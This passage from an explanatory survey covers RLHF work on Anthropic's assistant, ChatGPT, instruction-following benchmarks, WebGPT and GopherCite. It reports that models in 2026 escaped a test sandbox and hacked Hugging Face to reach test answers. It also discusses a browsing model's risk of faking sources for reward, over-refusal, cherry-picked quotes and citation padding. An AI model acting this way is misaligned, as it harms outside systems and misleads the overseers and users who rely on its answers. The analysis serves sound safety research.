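In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using conversations that contained almost no code. The larger models improved modestly on a standard programming test, while the smaller ones got worse. Giving the original model a good prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. These results support the idea that feedback carries over to other tasks, but mainly by making existing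 abilities easier to use.

### A helpful and harmless assistant

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic trained its model to resist harmful requests. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons through conversations. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse one. Crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

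Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which response was less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness did similarly badly at predicting which was more helpful. Larger reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to handle both. But some early policies recommended therapy at any hint of unhappiness. Refusing scores well on harmful requests and is much easier to learn than being helpful. The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful response, so they never showed the model what an excellent reply to a harmful request looked like. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed this.

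Bai and colleagues also retrained their reward models and policies about once a week on new comparisons. To check that this helped beyond adding more data, they trained two policies on the same number of comparisons. One used only responses from the original model, and the other used a mixture that included responses from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

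The alignment tax on Anthropic's models depended on their size. Small models got much worse at standard benchmarks, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did about as well as before when it contained some. Anthropic got this result without mixing in pretraining text. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly used different benchmarks, and Anthropic's set didn't include the reading comprehension and translation tests on which InstructGPT lost the most. But both used HellaSwag, and plain PPO had lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model on it, so the size of the tax must also depend on the details of training.

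In one test, crowdworkers preferred the assistant's responses to professional writers' responses 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned that this might not reflect performance on real tasks. They had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. Crowdworkers often chose responses with broken web links. One of the reward models scored a detailed but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The researchers doubted that RLHF was the best way to make models honest.

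### ChatGPT

OpenAI did not always use the full method for the models it sold. The InstructGPT models on its API in January 2022 were trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different procedure. Scale AI, in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, explained that text-davinci-002 had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on highly scored model answers. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used reinforcement learning and was released in November 2022, in the same week as ChatGPT.

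OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post for ChatGPT that it trained the model using the InstructGPT method with slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data. Trainers also ranked alternative replies at randomly chosen points in their conversations with the chatbot, and the company repeated the process several times.

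OpenAI's post used a question with a false premise to show ChatGPT's improvement over InstructGPT. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he died in 1506, then described what he might have thought. This is only one example. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still gave plausible but wrong answers and was often too wordy, which it attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

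Wrong answers were harder to fix because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". OpenAI found that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Demonstrations were also a problem because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, which differs from what the person writing the demonstration knows.

### How well current models follow instructions

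Leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, a widely used test of simple requirements such as a word count or a required keyword, but the test can overstate their ability. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that IFEval doesn't check whether an answer makes sense, and cites a finding that rewording its prompts can lower scores by up to 61.8%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new kinds of requirement, and found that most models had overfit to a small set of familiar ones.

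*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined IFBench's requirements into conversations of 4 to 10 user messages. A program checked whether the final answer met every requirement, and the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight attempts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4% of the tasks. The average success rate was 33.4% with one requirement, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Requests with several requirements are still difficult, as they were for InstructGPT, although the requirements can be quite artificial, such as putting a keyword at an exact position.

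Models did much better on the kinds of instructions that people give more often, such as keeping to a role or staying on a subject. According to AI judges, they followed 90.6% of these instructions. The average task had 6.8 of them, so a model that followed each one independently 90.6% of the time would follow them all only about half the time. The models' actual success rates on whole tasks ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%.

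Xu and colleagues found that models met requirements from the first message as often as those from the last, so forgetting was not the main problem. Reasoning before answering helped more than increasing model size. It raised the success rate of Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, on the program-checked tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%. Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters without reasoning added about 7 points. The study doesn't include the newest models, which may do better.

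### What preference training still does

Companies usually go through InstructGPT's three stages more than once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating their comparisons, reward models and safety policies.

Developers can now use a program's check as the reward for requirements that a program can verify. *VerIF* (2025) notes that most earlier work on instruction following relied on demonstrations or DPO, and gives a reason to try reinforcement learning. Models' success rate on IFEval was over 20% higher with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one, so they could already produce many of the right answers, and training could make those answers more common. However, a word count doesn't measure whether a story is good, and writing was the largest part of what InstructGPT's customers wanted.

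Preference training remains useful for that kind of request, though it may involve little new human labeling. The final stage of Amazon's recipe used no new comparisons, and Chang and colleagues took its prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues had collected in 2022.

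## Web search: how WebGPT was trained and what it showed

InstructGPT could draw only on its prompt and what it had learned in training, so it couldn't look up a fact or show where one came from. With WebGPT, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and used human feedback to improve the answers it wrote from what it found. The project also had a longer-term purpose. Hilton, one of its leaders, argued in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that making language models truthful was good practice for aligning far more capable systems. He expected that training on human judgments would make models much more truthful but would eventually not be enough.

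### From a question to an answer

Most of WebGPT's questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question that Nakano and colleagues picked at random from the test set was why we decided that certain words were "bad".

At each step, the program gives the model a written description of the browser that includes the question, a summary of past actions and the text of the current page at the cursor. The model responds with one command, and the program carries it out.

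| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and shows the results |
| Clicked on link | Opens the page with that link number |
| Find in page | Moves to the next place where some text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up | Moves one, two or three steps |
| Top, Back | Returns to the top of the page or to the previous page |
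| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense, End: Controversial | Stops without answering |

For the question about bad words, the model might search for "why are some words bad", open a result from Vermont Public Radio, scroll down and quote a paragraph. Each step starts with a fresh context, so the written summary is the model's only record of earlier steps. If the model scrolls past a useful paragraph without quoting it, it has to go back to use that paragraph.

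Browsing ends when the model gives an end command, uses up its actions (100 in the main evaluations) or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotes. An invalid command has no effect but still counts as an action. After browsing ends, the program shows the model only the question and the numbered quotes, each with its page title and web domain, and the model writes the answer from those.

In this case it had five quotes, three of them from the same Vermont Public Radio page. The answer cited two of those three and kept close to their wording.

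The researchers also had to stop the model from copying, so they removed all links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared a ten-word sequence with the question or with Reddit's reference answer.

### Why Bing needs a different kind of training

Neural networks are usually trained with gradients. The training program calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This works only if the calculation can pass through every step between the parameters and the loss.

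Some earlier systems made document retrieval one of those steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) presents a system in which a retriever gives each passage *z* a probability for the question *x*, and a generator gives the answer *y* a probability for each passage. In one version, the probability of the answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

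Suppose the retriever gives two passages a probability of 50% each, and the generator produces the right answer with probability 0.4 from the first and 0.1 from the second. The overall probability of a right answer is 0.25. Moving one percentage point from the second passage to the first raises it to 0.253, so training can adjust the retriever to favor the first passage.

No such calculation is possible with Bing, because OpenAI couldn't see or change its parameters, and replacing one word in a query can bring up a completely different set of pages. Imitation avoids the problem by training the model to assign a higher probability to the command that a person issued in the same situation. The loss doesn't depend on how Bing responds to that command.

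Reinforcement learning avoids it in another way. If *s*ₜ is the browser's state at step *t* and *a*ₜ the model's command, the log probability of everything that happens after the first state is

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The second sum describes how the web responds, and it doesn't depend on the model's parameters. It therefore disappears from the gradient, leaving

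$$\nabla E[R] = E\Big[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where *R* is the final reward. Training can make the commands in high-scoring episodes more probable without knowing how Bing chose its results. PPO builds on this with the baseline, clip and penalty that InstructGPT also used.

The disadvantage is that a long series of commands receives only one score, so learning takes many episodes. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that a fully differentiable system would train faster. But such a system couldn't have used a modern search engine, which was already very good at finding documents and had an up-to-date index. Its workings would also have been harder to inspect than a list of searches and clicks.

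### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 couldn't use the browser until it was trained on the commands. OpenAI built a graphical version for people, with nearly the same information and actions, and recorded how they used it to answer questions. Contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each. They also compared 21,548 pairs of answers, at about 10 minutes per pair. The two tasks took roughly 5,100 hours in total. ELI5 supplied 92% of the questions for the demonstrations and 98% for the comparisons.

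The comparisons took so long partly because labelers checked claims against the quoted passages. Most of the 56 contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, and the five most active supplied about half of the data. The researchers also did about 100 of the comparisons themselves. On these, labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other at a similar rate, even though they had much less time for each decision.

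*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) notes that each of the WebGPT comparisons it examined has only one annotator. Later researchers therefore can't tell which pairs were close and which were labeled carelessly.

### Best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on the demonstrations. It then trained reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. The researchers used the reward models for PPO and for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model browsed separately for each of the *n* answers.

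With the largest model, labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the fine-tuned model 68% of the time, a gain of 0.75 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. They preferred the PPO model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 58% of the time, a gain of 0.32 points. Applying best-of-*n* to the PPO model gave little improvement over applying it to the fine-tuned model.

The model behind WebGPT's best-known results was therefore not trained with reinforcement learning. It was pretrained and then trained to imitate demonstrations. Human comparisons affected its answers only through the reward model, which chose one of 64 attempts. The project is good evidence that learned human preferences can improve answers, but weaker evidence for using reinforcement learning to apply them.

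Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons for the difference. Best-of-64 uses more computing power per question, and making many attempts may help on any task. The usefulness of a link also can't be predicted, but 64 attempts can cover many more sites, and the reward model evaluates what they found afterward. PPO also needs careful tuning, which best-of-*n* doesn't.

Another explanation is that the reward model may have been less reliable on the kinds of answer PPO produced, because most of its training comparisons involved answers from fine-tuned models and best-of-*n*. PPO moved much further from the fine-tuned model than best-of-*n* did, which fits this explanation. The researchers stopped PPO on the largest model when its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model reached about 12 nats per episode, whereas best-of-64 can't exceed 3.2. PPO still gained less, and Gao and colleagues later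 found the same pattern in their experiments on overoptimization.

The researchers thought overoptimization might also explain why combining the methods helped so little, since both use the same reward model. In addition, PPO makes a policy's behavior less varied, leaving best-of-*n* with fewer different attempts to choose from. They didn't run experiments to separate these explanations.

PPO still had an advantage when developers could make only a few attempts per question. Differences in the answering step explained slightly more of the variation in reward than differences in browsing, although browsing took many more steps. The researchers had the model write 15 extra answers from the same quotes at the end of each episode, which roughly halved the number of episodes PPO needed.

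Much of the original gap between the fine-tuned model and the PPO model disappeared when the researchers tuned how long the fine-tuned model trained and how randomly it sampled. A less carefully tuned baseline would have made reinforcement learning look considerably better.

### WebGPT against people

The main evaluation compared the largest model's best-of-64 answers with answers that the human demonstrators had written using the same browser. Labelers preferred the model's answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, because they would not normally expect a model that only imitates people to beat them. They acknowledged that imitation could still beat people by averaging out their inconsistencies.

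Their other results support the first reading. If the Bradley-Terry model holds across these comparisons, win rates of 56% against the demonstrators and 68% against the fine-tuned model imply that the fine-tuned model would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time.

But the result doesn't show that WebGPT could research a question as well as a skilled person with an ordinary browser. The demonstrators were contractors who spent about 15 minutes on each answer, while the model had 64 attempts at each question. Labelers also judged the answers by the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training data, so the system was judged by the standard it had learned to meet.

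In a second test, OpenAI compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers, after removing WebGPT's citations and references because Reddit answers seldom have any. New contractors who hadn't seen the detailed instructions preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

Several features of this test favored WebGPT or made the result hard to interpret. Without references, the contractors had to check claims themselves, which is difficult even with a search engine. WebGPT's style still differed from Reddit's, so they could often have guessed which answer was which. They were told not to open links, which some Reddit answers relied on. Many ELI5 questions receive only a few low-effort answers. The top answer to a question about bad words, for instance, recommended a podcast and added that swear words and curse words are different. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with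 demonstrators more meaningful than this one, although the 69% figure from this test is more impressive.

The same test does show progress over earlier systems. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) described the previous leading system on an ELI5 benchmark. People preferred that system's answers to Reddit's only 23% of the time, with ties counted as they were for WebGPT, though it used far less computing power than even the smallest WebGPT.

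Krishna and colleagues found that their system hardly used the documents it retrieved. When they replaced the documents with random Wikipedia passages, people preferred the answers based on the original documents 40% of the time and those based on random passages 33% of the time, with the rest tied. In another setting, the answers based on random passages did slightly better. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, which helps explain how the system could do well without useful documents.

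WebGPT's results on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, are better evidence that browsing helped. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 of these questions, with and without WebGPT's answers as an aid. WebGPT's answers raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5% overall, and from 39.0% to 52.4% on questions that had no overlap with the TriviaQA training set. WebGPT used only its fine-tuned model, without a reward model, so the gain came from search and imitation.

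### Unfamiliar questions

TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, was much less like WebGPT's training questions. The largest WebGPT model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. All three WebGPT models did better than every GPT-3 model they were compared with, but worse than people. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT, but not for GPT-3.

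The second figure is more useful, because a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. The largest GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer.

People graded WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were graded automatically. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence. This accidentally left about 3% of the answers blank, and those counted as true but uninformative. Because GPT-3 had neither web access nor the extra training, the comparison can't show how much human preferences contributed.

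WebGPT's failures often came from relying on a poor source. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". It did better when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, replying that you might cut yourself. Nakano and colleagues thought that Bing's filtering and their own instructions to prefer trustworthy references had helped overall, but that the model had learned to choose sources on ELI5 questions, which seldom lead to unreliable pages. They suggested training it on questions designed to mislead it.

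Other problems came from the model's implicit assumptions. Of 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?", 20 contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight said that there is no standard wedding, but two of these, including the reward model's top-scoring answer, were referring only to American weddings. A small experiment also suggested that WebGPT was less accurate when a question assumed that a misconception was true.

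### Returns from more data and larger models

Human evaluations were too slow and noisy to measure small improvements, so the researchers estimated those improvements with a separate reward model. Its scores had predicted people's preferences well for best-of-*n*, but not for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Twice as many demonstrations | Policy's score rises by 0.13 |
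| Twice as many parameters in the policy | Policy's score rises by about 0.09 |
| Twice as many comparisons | Reward model's accuracy rises by about 1.8% |
| Twice as many parameters in the reward model | Reward model's accuracy rises by about 0.4% |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gain of 0.13 corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. Doubling the demonstrations would have taken another 1,550 hours. Matching the gain from best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations, if the trend continued. The 16,000 comparisons that made the best-of-64 gain possible took about 2,700 hours.

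The trends for model size were noisier than those for data. For a given amount of computing power per answer, sampling several answers but not too many generally worked best. The efficient combinations were 4 answers from the 760-million-parameter model, 16 from the 13-billion-parameter one and 64 from the largest.

### Other early systems that searched

Language models had used search engines before WebGPT. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, trained one network at Facebook to write a search query and another to write a reply using five of the resulting pages. They trained both on conversations in which one person could search the web. In their experiments, Bing supplied only the page addresses, and the text came from a stored copy of the web. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google chatbot that could use a calculator, a translator and a search system.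 It learned from about 40,000 turns of conversation in which crowdworkers had looked up facts and corrected its statements. If it drafted a reply saying Rafael Nadal was 31 and a search gave his age as 35, it could revise the reply before sending it. Unlike WebGPT, neither system could follow links or scroll through pages. Google used people's ratings to choose among LaMDA's candidate replies, much as OpenAI used comparisons to choose among WebGPT's answers.

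### The dispute over live web access

WebGPT had access to the live web during and after training. Nakano and colleagues wrote that if the model could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Even without a human demonstration, reinforcement learning would probably make the model do this more often if it happened to try it and earned a higher reward.

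The researchers considered the actual risk very low. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and they believed it was far from capable of using those abilities to gain wider access. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that even these actions can have side effects, since following a link on a badly designed site can log a user out or delete a file. Nakano and colleagues proposed that developers should need stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models web access, including during training. They also suggested tripwires, which are tests designed to detect early on whether a model is exploiting its access.

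Some people concerned with AI safety thought these precautions didn't address the larger danger. They objected that reinforcement learning on the web rewards a model for acting effectively where its mistakes can be permanent and people can't easily supervise it. They accepted that WebGPT itself was not dangerous, but expected it to encourage others to train more capable models in the same way.

Hilton took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to cause harm, so only very tight restrictions would improve safety much, and these would hinder research. He also argued that studying models with some access would reveal problems while the stakes were still low. But he saw training models on tasks that require real-world side effects as a clear line, and recommended careful thought before crossing it.

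The critics replied that even partial restrictions have value, because they make it harder for a model to learn to influence the outside world. They also feared that developers would come to treat web access as normal before they knew how to control it. Defenders of the project answered that a model able to do serious damage through a browser would probably find another way, and that relying on isolation could create a false sense of security. The two sides disagreed largely about whether early, harmless failures would make developers more careful or just get them used to failures.

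Incidents in 2026 gave each side some support. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that OpenAI models found an unknown software flaw, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models and software, because they had inferred that the answers to their test were there. This resembles the Wikipedia example because the models attacked an outside system to get a better score. It also supports Hilton's point that isolation protects less well against more capable models.

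The Anthropic cases are better evidence for the critics. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside company, models that should have been isolated had internet access, and they hacked three real organizations during tests with fictional targets. One model took several hundred rows of data from a company with the same name as its target. Anthropic found no sign that these models were trying to cheat, and working isolation might well have prevented the harm. Both companies were testing their models' hacking abilities, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about the risks of training a model to answer questions with a browser.

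## Citations as an aid to the human judge

It can take an expert to decide whether an answer is true, but a careful reader can often tell whether a quoted passage supports it. For example, a labeler who knows no physics can't judge a model's claim that the Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's without a source, but she can check whether a quote from an astronomy website gives the same figure. This is why OpenAI made WebGPT collect references, and DeepMind built its GopherCite system around the same idea.

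### Checking support instead of truth

Nakano and colleagues expected references to make human feedback more accurate and less noisy. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and two labelers who research the same claim on their own may find different sources and reach different conclusions. Researchers can write much clearer rules for comparing a claim with a fixed set of quotes, so labelers should agree more often.

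For each comparison, WebGPT's labelers first flagged questions that made no sense or that the model shouldn't answer. They then read one answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. The researchers did not ask labelers to look anything up. After doing the same for the other answer, labelers compared the two on points such as coherence and the amount of unsupported information, then gave an overall preference. The instructions told them to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, and then to whether it answered the question.

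The researchers trained the reward model only on the overall preference, and merged "much better" with "better". They tried training it to predict some of the other ratings as well, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, labelers had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons, and in the rest everything before the overall preference was optional. The claim-by-claim marks could therefore affect training only by making labelers more careful about their final choice.

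The WebGPT project did not test whether references reduced disagreement. Its labelers agreed with each other about as often as InstructGPT's, who had no references, but the two groups judged very different answers. Nakano and colleagues found that even with references, labelers had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. WebGPT's fabrications were usually mistakes in paraphrasing or combining its sources, so a labeler had to compare the answer's wording closely with the sources to catch them.

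### GopherCite's exact quotes

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which DeepMind built from its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Unlike WebGPT, GopherCite just sent the user's question to Google, read long extracts from the results, and gave an answer with a single supporting quote and the title of the page it came from.

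A language model can change a few words when it copies a passage. To prevent this, GopherCite uses constrained sampling. Special symbols in its output mark where the answer, the page title and the quote begin and end. The model can choose any token while it writes the answer, but once it opens a quote, a program blocks every token that would produce text not found in the documents. If a source reads "among the first domesticated animals", the model can't write "among the first wild animals" inside the quote unless another document contains those words. Without constrained sampling, the fine-tuned model produced exact quotes about 75% of the time. DeepMind's implementation was an unfinished prototype, so the researchers also penalized inexact quotes during reinforcement learning.

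DeepMind had Gopher write the demonstrations instead of paying people to write them. Given a few worked examples, the model generated tens of thousands of answers with quotes, and DeepMind fine-tuned it on about 5,000 that labelers had approved.

Labelers judged each answer in two ways before choosing the one they preferred:

- An answer was "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question.
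- It was "supported" if the quote was enough to convince the labeler that the whole answer was true.

An answer can easily be supported by its quote but implausible, or plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page making the same claim. Labelers marked this as supported but not plausible, because it explains nothing. When asked to name a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered Castleford. This was plausible, but labelers marked it as unsupported because the quote mentioned only the team, not the river.

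The researchers collected training data only from labelers who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. In the first round of recruitment, 24 of 100 candidates qualified. Labelers could use only what the app showed them, which didn't include the page's web address, and were told to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

The reward model trained on 33,242 pairs of answers. People had compared most of them, but the researchers generated 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In some of these, one answer gave a claim with its real evidence and the other gave the same claim with randomly chosen sentences. Like the labelers, the reward model received only the question, the answer and the quote, not the rest of the page.

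Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and 121 from ELI5. The table shows the percentage of answers that labelers judged both supported and plausible.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
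| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human-written answer with evidence | 83.5% | not tested |

Human feedback clearly helped, and choosing among many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did, as with WebGPT. The best results, 80% and 67%, have margins of error of six or seven points. They are probably also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the number of samples that worked best on these same questions. The researchers also kept only the ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, which made the set easier to answer with a source.

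Labelers preferred GopherCite's answers to the human-written ones 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 42.9% of the time on ELI5. WebGPT did much better against Reddit answers, but some of those answers had no sources. Some of GopherCite's labelers also seem to have decided by style. One commented that it was hard to choose when both answers gave much the same information in different words.

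### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when its reward model scores its best answer below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer but better answers. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of supported and plausible answers rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5.

GopherCite makes these gains by declining some questions it would have answered well. Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, it would give 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it answered everything. If it answered only 70, about 63 would be good and 7 bad, so it would avoid 13 bad answers and lose 17 good ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where it would avoid 19 bad answers and lose 11 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer.

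The reward model's score identified weak answers better than the probability the language model assigned to them. GopherCite scored 90% on Natural Questions, higher than the human-written answers, but it could skip hard questions and the human writers could not.

WebGPT learned from human demonstrations when to avoid a question, whereas GopherCite's developers can set how often it declines by adjusting the minimum reward-model score an answer needs. But a false answer with a convincing quote may well score above that minimum, and the system will then give it to the user.

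### Supported but false

To measure how far support can diverge from truth, Menick and colleagues had two groups of labelers judge the same GopherCite answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Labelers who saw each answer with its quote judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible. Labelers who saw the answers without the quotes, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. So at least 37% of the answers passed the first evaluation but failed the second.

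The original Gopher, which gave no quotes, scored 21.2% for truthful and informative answers, so learning to cite sources made almost no difference to this score. The share of truthful answers, informative or not, fell from 31.0% for Gopher to 22.4% for GopherCite, partly because GopherCite almost always tried to answer.

Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Labelers marked both answers as supported and plausible because the quotes are real and contain the claims, although the first quote describes an advertisement and the second a fictional world.

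The instructions required a quote to convince the labeler that the answer was true, and labelers' comments suggested they knew these answers were not literally true. Menick and colleagues noted that the training data hadn't covered such cases. They also identified the deeper problem that there may be no text to quote in support of a true answer. Few people would bother to write that Red Bull doesn't make you grow wings. But many articles debunk the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite quoted one and answered that question correctly.

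Some true claims are hard to prove with a short quote. To show that no American president was an AI researcher, a model would have to list the occupations of all of them. Rewarding quotable support therefore favors claims that someone has written down over those that rest on common sense or the absence of contrary evidence.

WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. WebGPT's labelers rated how trustworthy the sources were, which GopherCite's labelers could hardly do because they weren't shown a web address. This may explain part of the difference, but the two systems also used different language models and search methods.

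### Cherry-picked evidence

An accurate quote from a reliable source can still mislead if the model leaves out opposing evidence. Menick and colleagues gave the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others had failed to replicate it.

The reward can encourage selective quotation even if no one intends it to. Suppose one study finds that a supplement improves memory and nine find that it doesn't. One answer says the supplement works and quotes the positive study. Another says the evidence is mostly negative and quotes two of the negative studies. The labeler sees only the quotes, and no one compares them with the pages the model read but didn't quote. She will find every claim in both answers supported, and she may prefer the simpler, more confident one. If she does, training makes such answers more common.

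Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure encouraged models to pick references that labelers would find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represented the evidence. They expected the problem to worsen with more capable models and more subjective questions. Both teams suggested debate, in which another model looks for evidence against the claim, as a possible remedy.

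OpenAI's researchers saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question, but their evidence for this was weak. Their experiment on misconceptions used only 60 questions, too few to settle the matter. WebGPT was less accurate on questions such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" than on neutral or skeptical versions. However, it rejected the false beliefs more often than it endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this.

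*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou et al., 2025) tested public search assistants with 168 slanted debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" It counted an answer as one-sided unless it gave points both for and against. Among deep research products, which search the web at length and write a report with citations, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for GPT-5's to 95% for Microsoft Copilot's. This doesn't prove cherry-picking, because leading questions invite one-sided answers and the study did not check what evidence the products had found and omitted. But a user who reads only the cited pages would have trouble telling whether the evidence is that one-sided.

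### What users reward

Ordinary users don't have the detailed instructions that WebGPT's labelers followed, and may judge citations quite differently. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) studied this with a version of the voting site Chatbot Arena in which both models could search the web. Over seven weeks, it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

To find out which features of an answer went with winning votes, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model:

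$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \beta x)$$

Here *s* is the general strength of each model, *x* is the normalized difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. β was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length, so users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

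The researchers then examined whether the citations supported the claims attached to them. Checking every conversation would have cost too much, so they checked about 800. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the cited page, and labeled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. People checked some of its labels.

The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, a one-unit advantage in supporting citations corresponds to a 57.1% chance of winning, and a one-unit advantage in irrelevant citations corresponds to a 56.8% chance. The units are normalized, so these are not the effects of a single extra citation. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant association with votes, so the study found no evidence that users penalize them, but with such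 a small sample it could have missed a real effect.

These results are correlations, so they don't show that adding irrelevant citations to an answer would win it more votes. Answers with many citations may also be longer or more thorough, and users might be responding to that. Even users who opened the links might not have noticed many of the irrelevant citations, because some pages were loosely related to the claim and some claims went only slightly beyond the source.

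The association between votes and the number of citations was strongest when users asked for analysis. It was not significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as how to fix a program. This may be because people can try out instructions but often have no quick way to test an analysis, so they may look for other signs of quality.

Users voted slightly more often for answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly less often for answers that cited Wikipedia, so they did not simply favor traditionally reputable sources. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too out of date for questions about recent events.

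A reward model trained on votes like these could easily learn to reward the number of citations, as other reward models have learned to reward length. The policy could then raise its score by adding citations without checking them.

### How often citations hold up

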